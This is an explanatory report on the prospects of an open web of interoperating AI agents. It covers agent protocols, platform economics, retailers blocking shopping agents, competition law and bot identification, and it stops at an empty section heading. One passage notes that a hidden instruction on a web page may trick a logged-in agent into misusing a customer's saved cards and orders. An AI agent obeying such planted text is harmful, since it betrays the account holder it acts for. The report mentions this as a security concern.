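# How realistic an open, decentralized web of interoperating AI agents is

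## What an open web of agents would be

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions for a person or organisation, its principal. For example, an agent might compare hotels in Lisbon, pick one, pay for it and put the booking in its principal's calendar, whereas a chatbot that only suggests hotels is not an agent. An open web of agents is a network in which any agent can join, be found by other agents and deal with them without needing permission from any one company, much as anyone can put up a website and anyone else can visit it.

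No open web of agents exists yet at any scale, but its building blocks do. Several companies have launched agents for consumers, some businesses have agents that answer their customers, and freely available protocols let agents exchange messages. It is still unsettled whether agents will interact on an open network or inside systems run by a few companies that decide who takes part.

An assistant agent acts for a consumer, using her preferences, budget and calendar, and a service agent acts for a business, answering questions about its stock, prices and terms. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) expect the largest economic gains once the two deal with each other directly, because explaining one's situation to a new firm takes time and effort. A consumer who is unhappy with her tax preparer may stay because she would have to explain her finances again to a new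 one. Her assistant agent could give that information to many preparers' service agents within minutes.

When they wrote, few products paired the two. Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie answered people but gave other agents no way to connect. General-purpose agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft mostly worked by clicking through ordinary websites as a person would, so they could only make requests that the website let a person make. In their example, a caterer's website has only a basic contact form, so a person has to follow up on every unusual request, however capable the agent that fills in the form.

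### What the protocols settle

A protocol is a set of rules for the form and order of messages. Programs that follow the same protocol can work together even if their makers have never met. This is called interoperability. Two protocols matter most for agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers how an agent connects to its tools. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port, one socket for many devices. Under the protocol's *Specification* (2025), the application that contains the language model, called the host, connects to servers, and each server offers data to read, functions to run or ready-made prompts. An airline can put its seat search on one server instead of building a separate connection for every assistant. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains that a July 2026 release dropped the opening handshake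 between host and server, and each request now carries the information it needs.

The 2025 specification sets out principles for trust but no mechanisms to implement them. Hosts must obtain the user's consent before they run a tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Hosts should also distrust a server's description of its own tools unless the server is trusted, but the rules don't determine which servers are trusted. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) assigns permissions, security policy and user authorization to the host, so in practice much of that decision falls to the company that makes the assistant.

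The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers communication between agents. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card is a file that gives an agent's identity, abilities, address and login method. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an ID and a state, and an artifact is what the task produces.

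Suppose an assistant is arranging a conference dinner for forty. It fetches the caterer's card from a fixed address on the caterer's domain, finds catering among the listed skills and sends a message. The caterer's agent opens a task and reports it first as submitted, then as working. If it needs information about allergies, it sets the state to "input required" and waits for a reply, which the contact form could not do. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and a completed one delivers an artifact, here a quotation. The assistant never has access to the other agent's model, memory or internal plan. A2A keeps these hidden for every agent so that firms can deal with each other without opening their systems.

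The card is a self-description, so it doesn't prove that the caterer exists. It may carry a digital signature, but unsigned cards are also valid, as the website-auditing firm Lumar notes in *A2A agent card*, and a signature proves at most who issued the card. Ghumare remarks that the examples listed under an agent's skills, which other agents read when deciding where to send work, are closer to product copy than to documentation.

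How to find the caterer is also left largely open. Discovery means finding and ranking agents or services suited to a task. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft (the form in which engineers circulate proposals for internet standards), also includes learning enough about an agent to interact with it. Under the A2A project's guide, an assistant can look at the fixed address if it already knows the domain, or query a registry, which is a directory that lists agents with their identity, abilities and address. Alternatively, a developer can write the other agent's details into the software by hand. The protocol doesn't cover how an agent gets into a registry, and it leaves any checks on the agent's honesty to the registry operator. A later edition of the guide, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, still has no standard way for an assistant to query a registry. Newer proposals, such as the catalogue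 format in specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, try to fill this gap.

### Walled gardens and the web of agents

Rothschild and colleagues distinguish between unscripted and unrestricted interaction, which publicity for protocols tends to blur. Interaction is unscripted when agents can make any request of each other in natural language, without a predefined format. It is unrestricted when nobody limits which agents may deal with each other. Language models and protocols can make interaction unscripted, but better technology alone does not make it unrestricted, because that depends on market structure and governance.

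The paper calls restricted interaction an "agentic walled garden". A large firm gives consumers a free assistant but limits which service agents the assistant may deal with, as app stores limit the programs on a phone. The paper cites an early case from March 2025, when Meta gave businesses free service agents for their Facebook and Instagram pages that only users on Meta's platforms could reach.

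According to the paper, the operator of a walled garden can filter out fraudulent or shoddy service agents, make the good ones easy to find and rate, and insure users against an agent's mistakes. But a few operators could gain enough market power to take a large share of the profit from every sale and slow down competitors and new ideas. Walled gardens could also prevent a person's work assistant from coordinating with the one they use in private life.

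In the "web of agents", consumers and businesses own and manage their agents, and any agent can transact with any other. The assistant agent acts like a browser and the service agent like a website. Rothschild and colleagues expect this to bring more competition, wider access and new products. For example, a newspaper's agent might write an article for one reader that leaves out everything she has already read, for a payment too small to be worth a person's time. But many companies and governments would have to agree on standards, and the web would need dependable discovery, trust and security, which the operator of a walled garden supplies as part of the service.

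Intermediaries could therefore survive even where nobody needs them for communication. A travel platform, for example, also vets hotels, sells insurance and settles disputes. The paper's guess is that such firms would stay but earn less, because an assistant can switch between them with almost no effort. This requires the assistant to be free to switch, which it isn't inside a walled garden.

The paper offers a framework, but no data or model for estimating how likely either outcome is. Its ten authors work at Microsoft, and they name the company's Copilot among the assistants well placed to become a walled garden. Still, the distinction between what agents can do and whom they are allowed to do it with has held up well, as the retailers' behaviour in 2026 shows.

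### Five properties that people call "open"

The paper's two scenarios are end points, and the authors themselves mention something in between, a web of agents with "dominant discovery layers". There are a good many such mixtures, because "open" covers at least five properties:

- An open protocol. Anyone may read the rules and write software that follows them.
- Permissionless joining. An agent can start to take part without approval by an operator.
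- Open discovery. Anyone may build a directory or ranking of the agents on the network, and users have a real choice among several.
- Portable identity. An agent or its principal can move to another provider and keep its name, contacts and record.
- Many independent operators, none of which can control the whole. This is what "decentralized" means.

Email has the first of these, since its protocols are public and anyone with a domain name can, with some effort, run a mail server. Yet a few companies, Google being the best known, host a very large share of the world's mailboxes. Users can keep their address when they change providers only if they own its domain, so someone with a gmail.com address can't take it to another provider. An open protocol therefore doesn't guarantee many operators or a portable identity.

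A2A shows that a protocol can be free of any one company's ownership and still be used in closed systems. No company owns A2A any more. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists it next to MCP, and the foundation is part of the Linux Foundation. But a firm can use A2A only to connect agents inside its own products, and an outsider who follows the specification then has a valid agent card but no way to connect to those agents. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version of the card for use in a Google product, with fields for name, description, interfaces, version and skills. Lumar describes A2A as standard inside the enterprise platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google and rare on the open web.

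The World Wide Web has the opposite gap. Nobody needs permission to publish a site, many companies will host it, and a site that owns its domain can move between them. But most people find sites through one search engine, Google's. A site that falls out of its results stays online but loses most of the visitors who came that way. A web of agents could end up the same, with anyone able to join but almost every assistant looking for hotels through one directory. Rothschild and colleagues think some form of paid ranking is very likely on such a web, just as in a walled garden. A small hotel listed on page nine may do little better than one that is shut out.

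### One conference trip on three networks

A researcher in Manchester has a conference in Lisbon from Wednesday to Friday and a workshop in Porto on Saturday. She needs a flight out, a Lisbon hotel, a train to Porto on Friday evening, a guesthouse there and a flight home on Sunday. Her assistant agent can arrange the trip inside one company's platform, across a federation, or on an open network. In a federation, separately run systems exchange messages under shared rules and may refuse to deal with one another.

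| | One platform | Federation of approved firms | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits the agents? | The platform, which signs up airlines, hotels and railways on its own terms and usually supplies the assistant too | The members, under a common rulebook with an entry check; each may still refuse to deal with another | Nobody; the Porto guesthouse puts an agent card on its own domain and has joined |
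| Who ranks them? | The platform's algorithm, perhaps with paid places | Each assistant's provider, from a registry of members | The assistant, or whichever directory it consults |
| Who takes the payment? | The platform charges her once and pays the sellers, less its fee | Each seller, through payment systems that the rulebook names | Each seller, through any payment system that both agents support |
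| Who answers for an error? | The platform, as far as its terms go | The member at fault, after the federation's dispute procedure | Each seller for its own part, and perhaps the assistant's provider; nobody for the trip as a whole |

An error could arise if the cheapest flight leaves late on Tuesday and lands at 00:40 on Wednesday. The assistant asks the hotel for a room with arrival on Wednesday, and the hotel's agent books one from Wednesday afternoon. The researcher reaches the hotel at 01:30 and has no room for the night. Each agent handled the date defensibly, but they interpreted "arrival on Wednesday" differently.

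On the platform, one support desk handles both bookings and can see what happened. It can move her to another of the platform's hotels within minutes. It can also refuse, and then she has no one else to appeal to, because the same company wrote the terms, ran the assistant and judges the complaint. She would probably never have seen the Porto guesthouse if its owners had thought the platform's fee too high.

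Members of the federation share a rulebook but no common desk. The rules can require that a room for a guest who lands before dawn be booked from the night before, and that members keep records of what their agents agreed. Airlines have long had similar arrangements for selling tickets that include another airline's flight. The weakness is that existing members write the entry check, and a guesthouse with six rooms may fail it or never apply.

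On the open network she has the widest choice and the cheapest room, but she has to take her dispute to several parties she doesn't know. The hotel can argue that it delivered what the assistant ordered, and the assistant's provider can argue that the hotel's agent should have asked for the flight time. If both used A2A, the task has a number and a history, which are useful evidence, but the protocol has no rule about who pays for the taxi and the second hotel. That rule would have to come from a contract, a payment system or a court.

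A real service could combine features from different columns. For example, an open network might contain a travel federation, and a platform might admit outside assistants but still control ranking and payment.

### Consumer agents in late 2026

Agents that shop and book are now ordinary consumer products. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, can browse, choose and check out for a shopper, though *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. OpenAI's dots, announced the same month, make travel arrangements and schedule meetings (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). They run on cloud computers, can connect to thousands of apps and have approval controls for their actions (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*).

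More than 10 million people had used Meta's agent, Muse, by October, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the sales it helps to complete. Far fewer people have booked anything through an agent at the large service platforms. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Uber figures showing that agents booked four rides and 500 food deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries, or fewer than two in a million. DoorDash, another delivery company, has counted perhaps several hundred agent orders since the agents appeared.

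These numbers are better evidence about short errands than about agents in general. Uber's chief executive put the median time to order a ride by hand at 50 seconds, so an agent can save little time. The conference trip is a better test, but there is less evidence about it. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day and called the number that come through agents immaterial. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said this is because people enjoy planning their travels. That may be true of holidays, but few people plan a work trip for pleasure, and Airbnb is building its own agent.

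Where agents can buy things, each retailer has mostly decided for itself how much access to give them. Albu's *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026) reports that Muse can pay through Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service, in stores that run on Shopify's software, but that Amazon blocks Muse. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents away from its own checkout. About 61 million US consumers begin their shopping research with AI, yet 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own site, which bars outside agents.

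A checkout that accepts orders from software does less than a service agent, which can also answer questions and make offers. Among the big retailers, Walmart has come closest to providing such an agent. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini assistant, Walmart's agent Sparky takes over the basket. Google's agent hands the customer to Walmart's, but this happens inside a product that Google controls.

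Outside such arrangements, an assistant has very little to talk to. In July 2026 Kin Lane, who catalogues the interfaces that companies offer to other people's software, checked every web host in the catalogue for an A2A agent card. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports that 20,185 hosts answered and 65 providers had a card, about 0.3 percent. Lumar could not identify any public publishers, but Lane's list contradicts this, since it includes companies such as Cloudflare. Lane's sample consists of companies that already cater to software, so the share across the whole web is probably lower. Some of the cards Lane found, including the one from the live-music archive Phish.in, lead to an MCP server, which offers tools for an agent to use, rather than to an agent.

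## Why platforms restrict outside agents, and when they open up

Outside assistants have few service agents to talk to, partly because such agents are new and partly because some of the largest shops deliberately keep assistants out. Amazon blocks other companies' agents, while Walmart has put its own agent in Google's assistant. Both firms run platforms, which bring buyers and sellers together and earn something from each sale. The economic case for keeping agents out is that they don't look at advertisements, make it easier to buy elsewhere, and move the customer relationship to whoever runs the assistant.

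### What a platform loses to an agent

A person who searches Amazon for a kettle scrolls past several that sellers have paid to place near the top. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from placements like these. An agent can read forty listings as easily as four, and it won't buy other products on impulse. If enough shoppers use agents, sellers will pay less for these placements.

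Investors have taken the same threat to Google seriously. *What if disruption really happens* (Goehsl, 2026) reports that shares in Google's parent company fell 7.3%, losing about $150 billion in market value, after an Apple executive told a US court that Apple meant to add AI search to its Safari browser. The fall reflects investors' fear on one day, not lost advertising. Advertising may also move to the assistant, since the company that runs it can sell places in its recommendations, but the shop would still lose the money.

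Agents also make switching easier. Suppose a rival shop sells a kettle for 3 less, but the shopper would pay 4 to avoid opening an account there and typing in her address and card number. She stays with her usual shop. Her agent can do all that in seconds, so the usual shop has to match the price or lose the sale. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, warns businesses that brand and loyalty lose force when agents compare offers this fast, and that a shop may end up merely filling orders. This is a little overstated, because someone who has paid Amazon for a year of fast delivery gets it only on Amazon orders, and a competent agent will count that in Amazon's favour.

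As for the customer relationship, a shop that sells on its own site sees what people searched for, what they looked at and what they left in the basket. When an assistant places the order, the shop may see only the order. The assistant's operator sees the rest, for this shop and every other, and Neely expects that data to be valuable for advertising and for charging different customers different prices. This is the premise that retailers' behaviour supports best. Walmart accepts orders from other companies' assistants, but Forrester's *Agentic Payments in B2C Commerce* (2026) reports that it wants its own agent, Sparky, to keep the customer's basket and loyalty points even inside those assistants.

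### Connecting a large network to a small one

Economists worked out much of the argument before the web existed. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled products, such as telephones, that are worth more to each buyer when more people use them. They found that firms with large networks tend to resist making their products compatible with others, even when doing so would benefit society as a whole, while firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility.

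Suppose one messaging network has 80 users and another has 20, and people value a network by the number of users on it. The large network is worth 80 to each user and the small one 20, so the large one can charge up to 60 more before anyone prefers its rival. If the two connect, everyone can reach 100 people. The small network's users gain access to 80 more people and the large network's users to 20 more, and the large network can no longer charge extra for its size.

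When a network of 80 people connects to a network of 20, the users of each gain the same number of links as a group. Eighty people each gain 20 contacts and 20 people each gain 80, which makes 1,600 new links in both cases. But the owner of the larger network loses, because its rival's network is now as good as its own.

Jacques Crémer, Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole extended the argument in *Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (2000), a study of the long-distance networks that carry internet traffic. In their model, the quality of a connection, θ, ranges from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. If one network has 80 users and the other has 20, the large network is worth 80 + 20θ to a user and the small one 20 + 80θ, a gap of 60(1 − θ). At θ = 0.5 the values are 90 and 60, so a slow or unreliable link still leaves the large network half the advantage it would have with no connection.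 A bad link also makes both networks less attractive to people who haven't joined either, so the large firm attracts fewer new customers. It gains from a bad link only if its lead in existing users is big enough to outweigh that loss.

The argument applies to shopping, but less strongly. Shoppers go to Amazon for its many sellers, not to meet other shoppers, and the sellers are there because of the shoppers. If every assistant could search Amazon and a thousand small shops together, a seller could reach nearly as many buyers from a small shop, and Amazon's size would matter less. But shoppers can already use several shops at once, so size was never as strong an advantage in retail as in telephones. A retailer that shows agents its catalogue but not its checkout offers something like θ = 0.5.

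### When opening pays

Suppose a platform earns 10 in commission and 5 in advertising on each order a person places, but only the commission on orders placed by agents. A hundred orders bring in 1,500 when people place them and 1,000 when agents do. If all orders move to agents, the platform earns more by opening up only if orders rise by more than half, to above 150.

That assumes everyone switches to an agent. If only a share s of existing orders moves to agents, the platform loses 5s per original order. If opening also brings in new orders through agents, equal to a fraction g of the original number, the platform gains 10g per original order. Opening is therefore a net gain when g is greater than s/2. Other assumptions change the answer more.

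| Assumption | Rise in orders needed |
|---|---|
| All orders move to agents | More than 50% |
| Only a fifth of orders move | More than 10% |
| All move, and the assistant's operator takes 2 per agent order | More than 87.5% |
| All move, and each order costs the platform 6 to handle | More than 125% |
| All move, and the platform charges agents 3 per order | More than 15.4% |
| All move, but staying closed would lose a fifth of orders to rivals | More than 20% |

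The handling cost makes the largest difference because it comes out of the commission, while advertising costs the platform almost nothing to deliver. After handling, the platform keeps 9 from an ordinary order but only 4 from an agent order, so it will underestimate how much it has to lose if it looks only at revenue.

The last row shows a reason to open. If rivals let agents in and shoppers follow, the closed platform no longer keeps its 1,500. If it would lose more than a third of its orders by staying closed, it earns more by opening, even if opening brings in no new orders. If only a fifth of orders would move to agents, that threshold drops to one order in fifteen. Platforms can therefore stay closed comfortably as long as the others do, but they may all open soon after a large one does.

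Little real data is available for this example. Forrester cites a report by The Tech Buzz that people who used Sparky inside ChatGPT bought at roughly 70% of the rate of those on Walmart's own site. If that held for everyone, the platform in the example would need as many visits to get its 150 orders as it used to need for 214. But people who ask ChatGPT about a product may be further from buying than people who go to Walmart directly, so the figure doesn't show how often the same shoppers would have bought on Walmart's site. Agents also still bring so few orders that platforms are basing their decisions on what they expect to happen, rather than on losses they have already seen.

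### What Amazon and eBay have done

A website's robots.txt file lists programs that the owner wants to keep away from some or all of its pages, though programs can ignore it. In the summer of 2025, Amazon added bots from Google, Meta and several other AI companies to its file. That autumn, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*, eBay added "buy for me" agents to its own file and named Perplexity and Anthropic among the companies to block.

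eBay then wrote the ban into its contract with users. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, was first to report the change, which took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026. As PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes it, the clause covers buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". All of these remain possible with eBay's permission. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* presumes that OpenAI is exempt, because eBay had worked with it to try out an agent called Operator. The clause is closer to an admissions policy than to a ban.

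eBay is a useful test of the theory because it is far smaller than Amazon. If size decided the matter, eBay should welcome agents, which would show its listings next to Amazon's. Advertising explains the choice better. By the companies' own accounts for 2024, it made up about 16% of eBay's revenue and 9% of Amazon's. At Walmart, which has been readier to deal with outside assistants, the share was under 1%, although advertising contributes much more than that to Walmart's profit. Three firms can't settle the question, and Walmart also differs from the other two in making most of its sales in physical stores.

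The platforms give other reasons. eBay says it wants to protect human buyers' experience and stop uncontrolled bots from harming service and revenue, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. Amazon argues in its lawsuit against Perplexity that Perplexity's browser agent puts customers' data at risk. These concerns are reasonable. An agent logged in to someone's account can see their past orders and use their saved cards, and a hidden instruction on a web page may trick it into misusing that access. Agents can also put a heavy load on a site's servers, since one that checks 300 listings before buying a kettle requests far more pages than a person would.

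Orders placed by agents can add customer service and return costs for the platform. Much of what people sell on eBay is used, and if an agent misses the words "lid cracked" in a description, eBay has to settle the dispute. In the example above, suppose each return costs the platform 6, and that people return 10% of what they order themselves and 20% of what their agents order. After these costs, an ordinary order brings in 14.4 on average and an agent order 8.8. Orders would have to rise by 64%, instead of 50%, before the platform earned more by opening up.

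None of this explains why a platform should choose agents by negotiation. If the problem is security, the platform could publish a standard and admit every agent that meets it. The Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, proposes that a neutral body certify agents and that platforms then admit them on equal terms, much as telephone companies had to let competitors connect. Amazon's case is also a little weaker because in April 2025 it introduced Buy for Me, an agent that shops on other companies' websites.

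Still, a firm can profit from a rule and also be right about the danger. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, argues that regulators must assess security objections with tests that could confirm or reject them, and should examine the safeguards on the firm's own assistant at the same time. This seems right, though it requires a regulator with access to both systems.

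### Why the same firms publish open standards

Ten assistants and a thousand shops need 10,000 connections if every pair builds its own. With a shared protocol, each assistant and shop builds only one, for a total of 1,010. This saves both sides money, whether or not a shop admits every assistant. Both sides also have a strategic reason to share a protocol, because a company profits when the things people use with its product become cheap and plentiful. An assistant is worth more if it works with every shop, and a shop does better if many assistants compete to send it customers. So each side wants to open the link between them while keeping its own part closed.

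This explains how companies that block each other's agents can sit on the same committees. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which now also hosts A2A, when the Linux Foundation set it up in December 2025. The AAIF's board controls the budget and admits projects, while each project's maintainers decide on technical changes. So Anthropic can no longer rewrite MCP alone to suit its own assistant, and competitors can build on it with less fear of that. But members don't promise to allow outside agents on their platforms. Amazon's cloud business was a founding member, and Amazon blocks Meta's Muse from its store.

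WebMCP, a browser standard proposed by engineers at Google and Microsoft, applies the same idea to ordinary web pages. A page gives the browser a list of functions that an agent can call directly instead of clicking through forms. For example, a hotel's page might offer a function that takes a date and a number of guests and returns the free rooms. Agents make fewer mistakes this way and waste less of the site's capacity. The site's owner also gets finer control, because they can offer a function for searching without offering one for booking.

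For shopping there are now at least five overlapping protocols, as poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, lists them.

| Protocol | Main companies behind it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, Shopify and retailers | The shopping process, from product data to after-sale service |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout inside an assistant |
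| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa and Cloudflare | Proof of an agent's identity |
| Personal Agent Protocol ("Poppy") | Sierra and Meta | Signing in to a business and the customer's permission |
| Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol | Decagon and Instinct | Identity and the customer's authority, between agents |

Membership also overlaps. *The Agentic Commerce Frontier*, a newsletter, reported in April 2026 that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe had joined the council that steers UCP. UCP lets shops keep some connection to their customers. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* explains that an agent can link a customer's account at a shop so that she keeps her loyalty benefits. None of the five protocols determines which shop an assistant should recommend.

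Poppy is the newest attempt to connect consumers' agents with businesses. Meta and Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, announced it on 6 October 2026 with partners including Walmart, Stripe and Shopify. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, notes that Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's protocol. On 9 October, Sierra published a first draft and named 35 more partners, including OpenAI and Visa. Neither list includes Anthropic, Google or Amazon.

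Under the draft, an agent fetches a file from a fixed address on the business's website to learn how to connect. It can start as a guest, for example to check stock or read the returns policy. If the task requires an account, the customer signs in through OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. She then decides whether the agent may only read or also make changes. The business decides whether the agent has to use the website, a software interface or the business's own agent. The draft doesn't cover payments.

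Each partner benefits. Walmart can send every visiting assistant to Sparky, and Sierra can sell agents to businesses that don't have one. A common way to sign in would let Meta apply its planned fee on Muse's sales to more businesses. Neely argues that the money seldom comes from an open standard like the protocol itself, but goes to whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the session. Neely advises businesses to ask whether an agent without certification, or with a different payment system, could still reach them.

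### Whether the gate moves to the assistant

Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) argues that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the institute's reasoning. A dominant assistant could charge shops excessive commissions, favour those that pay, and set prices using what it knows about each customer. Today's tech giants have a head start because they can connect an assistant to products that people already use. Colville counts 29 such products at Google, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and 18 at Microsoft.

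In *Opinion 26-A-05* (2026), France's Autorité de la concurrence put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, and found that some agents are becoming platforms themselves. Of the three companies, only Google was already a gatekeeper. The figures fit better with a possibility that *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) raises, which is that challengers might use agents to unseat the incumbents, "retaining the structure of the platform economy while changing those at its head", so that a hotel, for example, would pay commission to OpenAI instead of Booking.com and be no freer than before.

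The best reply to the institute is that nobody's position is secure. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from a think tank often sceptical of competition rules, suggests that AI applications may change who the intermediaries are, so rules written for today's giants could soon be out of date. ICLE also points to the rapid release of new models as a sign of intense rivalry, with newcomers trying to get their assistants into as many products as possible. Colville's own list supports this, as it shows that six large companies, from OpenAI to xAI, have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. Colville also accepts that the dangers are smaller where people can easily switch agents.

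But competition between assistants protects their users more than it protects shops. Mark Armstrong's *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006) shows that if each consumer uses only one platform, businesses can reach that consumer only through it, however many other platforms exist. Platforms compete fiercely for consumers, often by giving the service away, and recover the money from the businesses that want to reach them. Free assistants that charge shops a commission would fit this pattern.

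How much an assistant can charge a shop depends on how many of the assistant's customers would buy there without it. Suppose the shop makes 8 on an order before any fee, and a fraction r of those customers would still come if the shop refused to deal with the assistant. Refusing leaves the shop with an average of 8r per order, so it will pay a fee of up to 8(1 − r). The assistant can charge at most 0.8 if nine in ten customers would come anyway, and at most 7.2 if only one in ten would.

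An open protocol raises r somewhat, because a shop that builds one connection can serve every assistant, and a customer who changes assistants will still find it. It doesn't help when a customer never notices that the shop is missing. Someone who wants a particular brand of running shoe will look elsewhere if her assistant can't buy it, but someone who asks for "a kettle" will accept whichever one the assistant offers. Well-known brands and very large shops can therefore refuse an assistant, as Amazon does, while a guesthouse with six rooms mostly can't. The businesses that would gain most from an open protocol are also the most exposed to the assistant's fee. Sine (2026) raises this worry for small firms in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, and has a commercial interest in it as an executive of GoDaddy, which sells them web addresses.

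The other way to limit the fee is to make it easy for people to use several assistants. The law can do more here than a protocol can. The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates the largest platforms. Under the reading in *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, the company behind a dominant operating system must let people remove its built-in agent unless the phone can't work without it, and must give outside agents the same access to the phone's features as its own agent. In July 2026 the European Commission applied this to Android and, as Bologa reports, ordered Google to open 11 features to rival AI services. A user can then have a second assistant read her calendar and send messages for her as well as Google's does. But she will have to trust another company with her private information, and it may be hard to transfer what the first assistant has learned about her tastes and habits.

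## Access without the platform's consent

An online shop that refuses to deal with AI agents still needs a website that people can use, and an agent that can read pages and press buttons can, in principle, use it too. Marro and Torr (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that platforms will therefore lose the power to refuse. They call the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services can exchange data and use each other's functions through an AI adapter, even if neither has built an interface for it. Their argument has four steps.

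1. Agents can use interfaces made for people.
2. Agents can translate between data formats, so connecting two services costs very little.
3. Platforms can't block agents at a cost they would accept.
4. Customers can therefore leave a platform, or use several at once, and lock-in fails.

The argument also holds only if the law permits such agents. The paper treats legal restrictions as a risk to manage, but a platform that can't block an agent technically may still be able to sue the company that makes it.

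### Using pages made for people

The main evidence for the first step is WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Marro and Torr report that the best success rate rose from 8.87% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, against 78.24% for people. The copies don't try to keep agents out, so these scores measure skill and provide little evidence about access. Some real sites also check who is present, for example when a bank asks for a fingerprint, and a better model won't get an agent past that check.

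Agents are also good at translating data between platforms. If a seller wants to move 400 listings to a marketplace that uses different fields for size, condition and postage, an agent can match the fields. According to the paper, agents sometimes invent a match or drop a field without anyone noticing. If an agent gets each field right 99% of the time and a listing has 20 fields, only about 82% of listings arrive without an error. But the agent can also write a small conversion program that the seller checks once and reuses, which prevents most of these errors.

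The agent can't move the seller's reputation. It can copy 4,000 good ratings as text, but buyers on the new site have little reason to believe them, and the old buyers are still on the old site. Agents do make it easier to sell in several places at once. The seller's agent could list each item on five marketplaces and withdraw it from the other four when it sells. But she still needs an account on each marketplace, and each one decides whether to give her one. For this reason, Marro and Torr's prediction that agents will nearly eliminate network effects seems too strong.

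### How a site tells an agent from a person

Until about 2024, sites had a workable system for controlling automated access. Most programs obeyed a site's robots.txt file. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how sites identified the rest by the name a program gave for itself, the reputation of its IP address, traces left by automated browsers, and request rates too high for a person.

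These signals are much weaker against an agent that works inside its user's own browser, because it shares her IP address, login and browser software and can work at her pace. The identification string a browser sends was never reliable either. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that Chrome's string also mentions Mozilla and Safari, and that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave mostly present themselves as Chrome, because many sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise.

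A stricter filter catches more agents but also turns away more people. Suppose 10,000 visitors come to a shop and 200 of them are agents. A filter that catches 90% of agents and mistakes 1% of people for agents stops 180 agents and 98 customers. If only 50 of the visitors are agents, it stops 45 agents and about 100 customers. This is the argument for Marro and Torr's third step, and it is a good one while agents are rare.

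But a platform can make agents too unreliable to sell without catching every one. An assistant that gets through two times in three will complete four weekly grocery orders in a row only about one time in five, and few people would keep using it. A company with millions of users is also easy to find and has lawyers who respond to legal demands. So the third step may hold for a determined hobbyist but fail for the assistants that most people would use.

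Signed identification lets a site check who operates an agent instead of guessing. Engineers at the network company Cloudflare started the leading proposal, Web Bot Auth, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is turning it into a standard. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one at a fixed address on its own domain, and signs the agent's requests with the other, which it keeps secret. The site fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. A program that copies the agent's name can't produce the signature without the secret key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same method.

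A valid signature identifies an agent's operator, but it doesn't prove that a customer sent the agent or that the agent will behave well. A site can also use the signature to refuse the agent as easily as to admit it. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. An agent that complies can't log in, so it can't buy anything from a customer's account. Its operator has no reason to sign unless the site offers something in return. A site may also admit only a dozen signers it knows, which could shut out small operators.

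### The blocks of autumn 2026

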